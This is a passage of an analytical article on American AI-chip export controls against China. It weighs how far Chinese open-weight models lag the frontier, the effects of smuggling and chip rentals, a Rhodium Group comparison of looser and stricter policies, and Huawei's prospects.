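The gap in model quality is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind in October. Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have developed but not released, so China's true lag is probably longer.

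A sevenfold difference in computing power would suggest a longer lag. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for frontier training runs grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If a Chinese developer's runs were always a seventh as large as an American rival's, and nothing else mattered, its models would be about 16 months behind. A three-month lag corresponds to a difference in training compute of only about 1.4 times, and a seven-month lag to about 2.3 times.

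Smuggled chips may explain some of the discrepancy, but so could several other factors. Chinese developers can concentrate their best chips on a few large training runs. They can use efficient algorithms, including ones that American researchers have published. They can train on the outputs of American models, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing with Anthropic's Fable. They can also rent chips abroad. Stanciuc reports that an earlier model, Kimi K3, drew attention to this route. Nobody has published enough about these models' training to show how much each factor contributed.

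It is hard to judge a country's computing power by how far its best open-weight model lags behind the frontier. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo.

Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier, as Huang and other critics say, but that doesn't show that the controls have failed. The controls may affect how many people a company can serve more than how good its best model is. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. That roughly matches the gap in computing power, though lower prices and a lack of access to some foreign customers could also explain the revenue gap.

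### Looser and stricter controls

Research by the consultancy Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares what might happen under two different American policies. In the looser scenario, President Trump strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the government enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and cancels the H200 licences. Rhodium measures how many times more computing power the United States has installed than Chinese companies can use, wherever their chips are:

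| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strictness of the controls matters most if Chinese chipmakers struggle. In that case, the American lead in 2030 is more than three times as large under strict controls as under loose ones. If Chinese production grows quickly, the lead is less than twice as large under strict controls. Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei makes slow growth seem more likely.

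Strict enforcement raises the 2027 lead from 6 times to 12 times, which means it halves the computing power available to Chinese companies. Stopping smuggling wouldn't be enough to do that. Smuggled chips made up only 16% of the total at the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's estimates, and the ones already in China would stay there. Most of the reduction would have to come from cutting rentals and lawful H200 sales.

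Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. It also argues that Washington would have to stop smuggling and unregulated renting under either policy. Even a government that wanted to sell China more computing power would have little to bargain with if Chinese companies could get it without permission.

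### Which premises survive

A laboratory that wants a few servers can probably find them if it pays enough. But China's large AI companies do not seem able to get all the chips they want. If they could, we would not expect a leakage rate of about a fifth or prices five times the American level. The "training bottleneck" that analysts describe also suggests that these companies are short of chips.

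At least until November 2026, the best argument that the controls were futile was that Chinese companies could rent AI chips. The new rule threatens that access. In response, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. But existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so the small rise in chip rental prices in China doesn't yet show how much capacity Chinese companies will lose.

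There is good evidence that bans reward smugglers and that Chinese models stay close to the frontier. Both can be true while China has a severe shortage of chips, so neither implies that the controls are useless.

The claim about Huawei is the hardest to settle. The evidence for the next few years is against it, because Huawei is shorter of equipment and memory than of customers. But 方, citing Reuters, notes that large Chinese companies are already moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips. If that money eventually helps Chinese manufacturers overcome their bottlenecks, the controls could harm the United States more in the 2030s than they do now.
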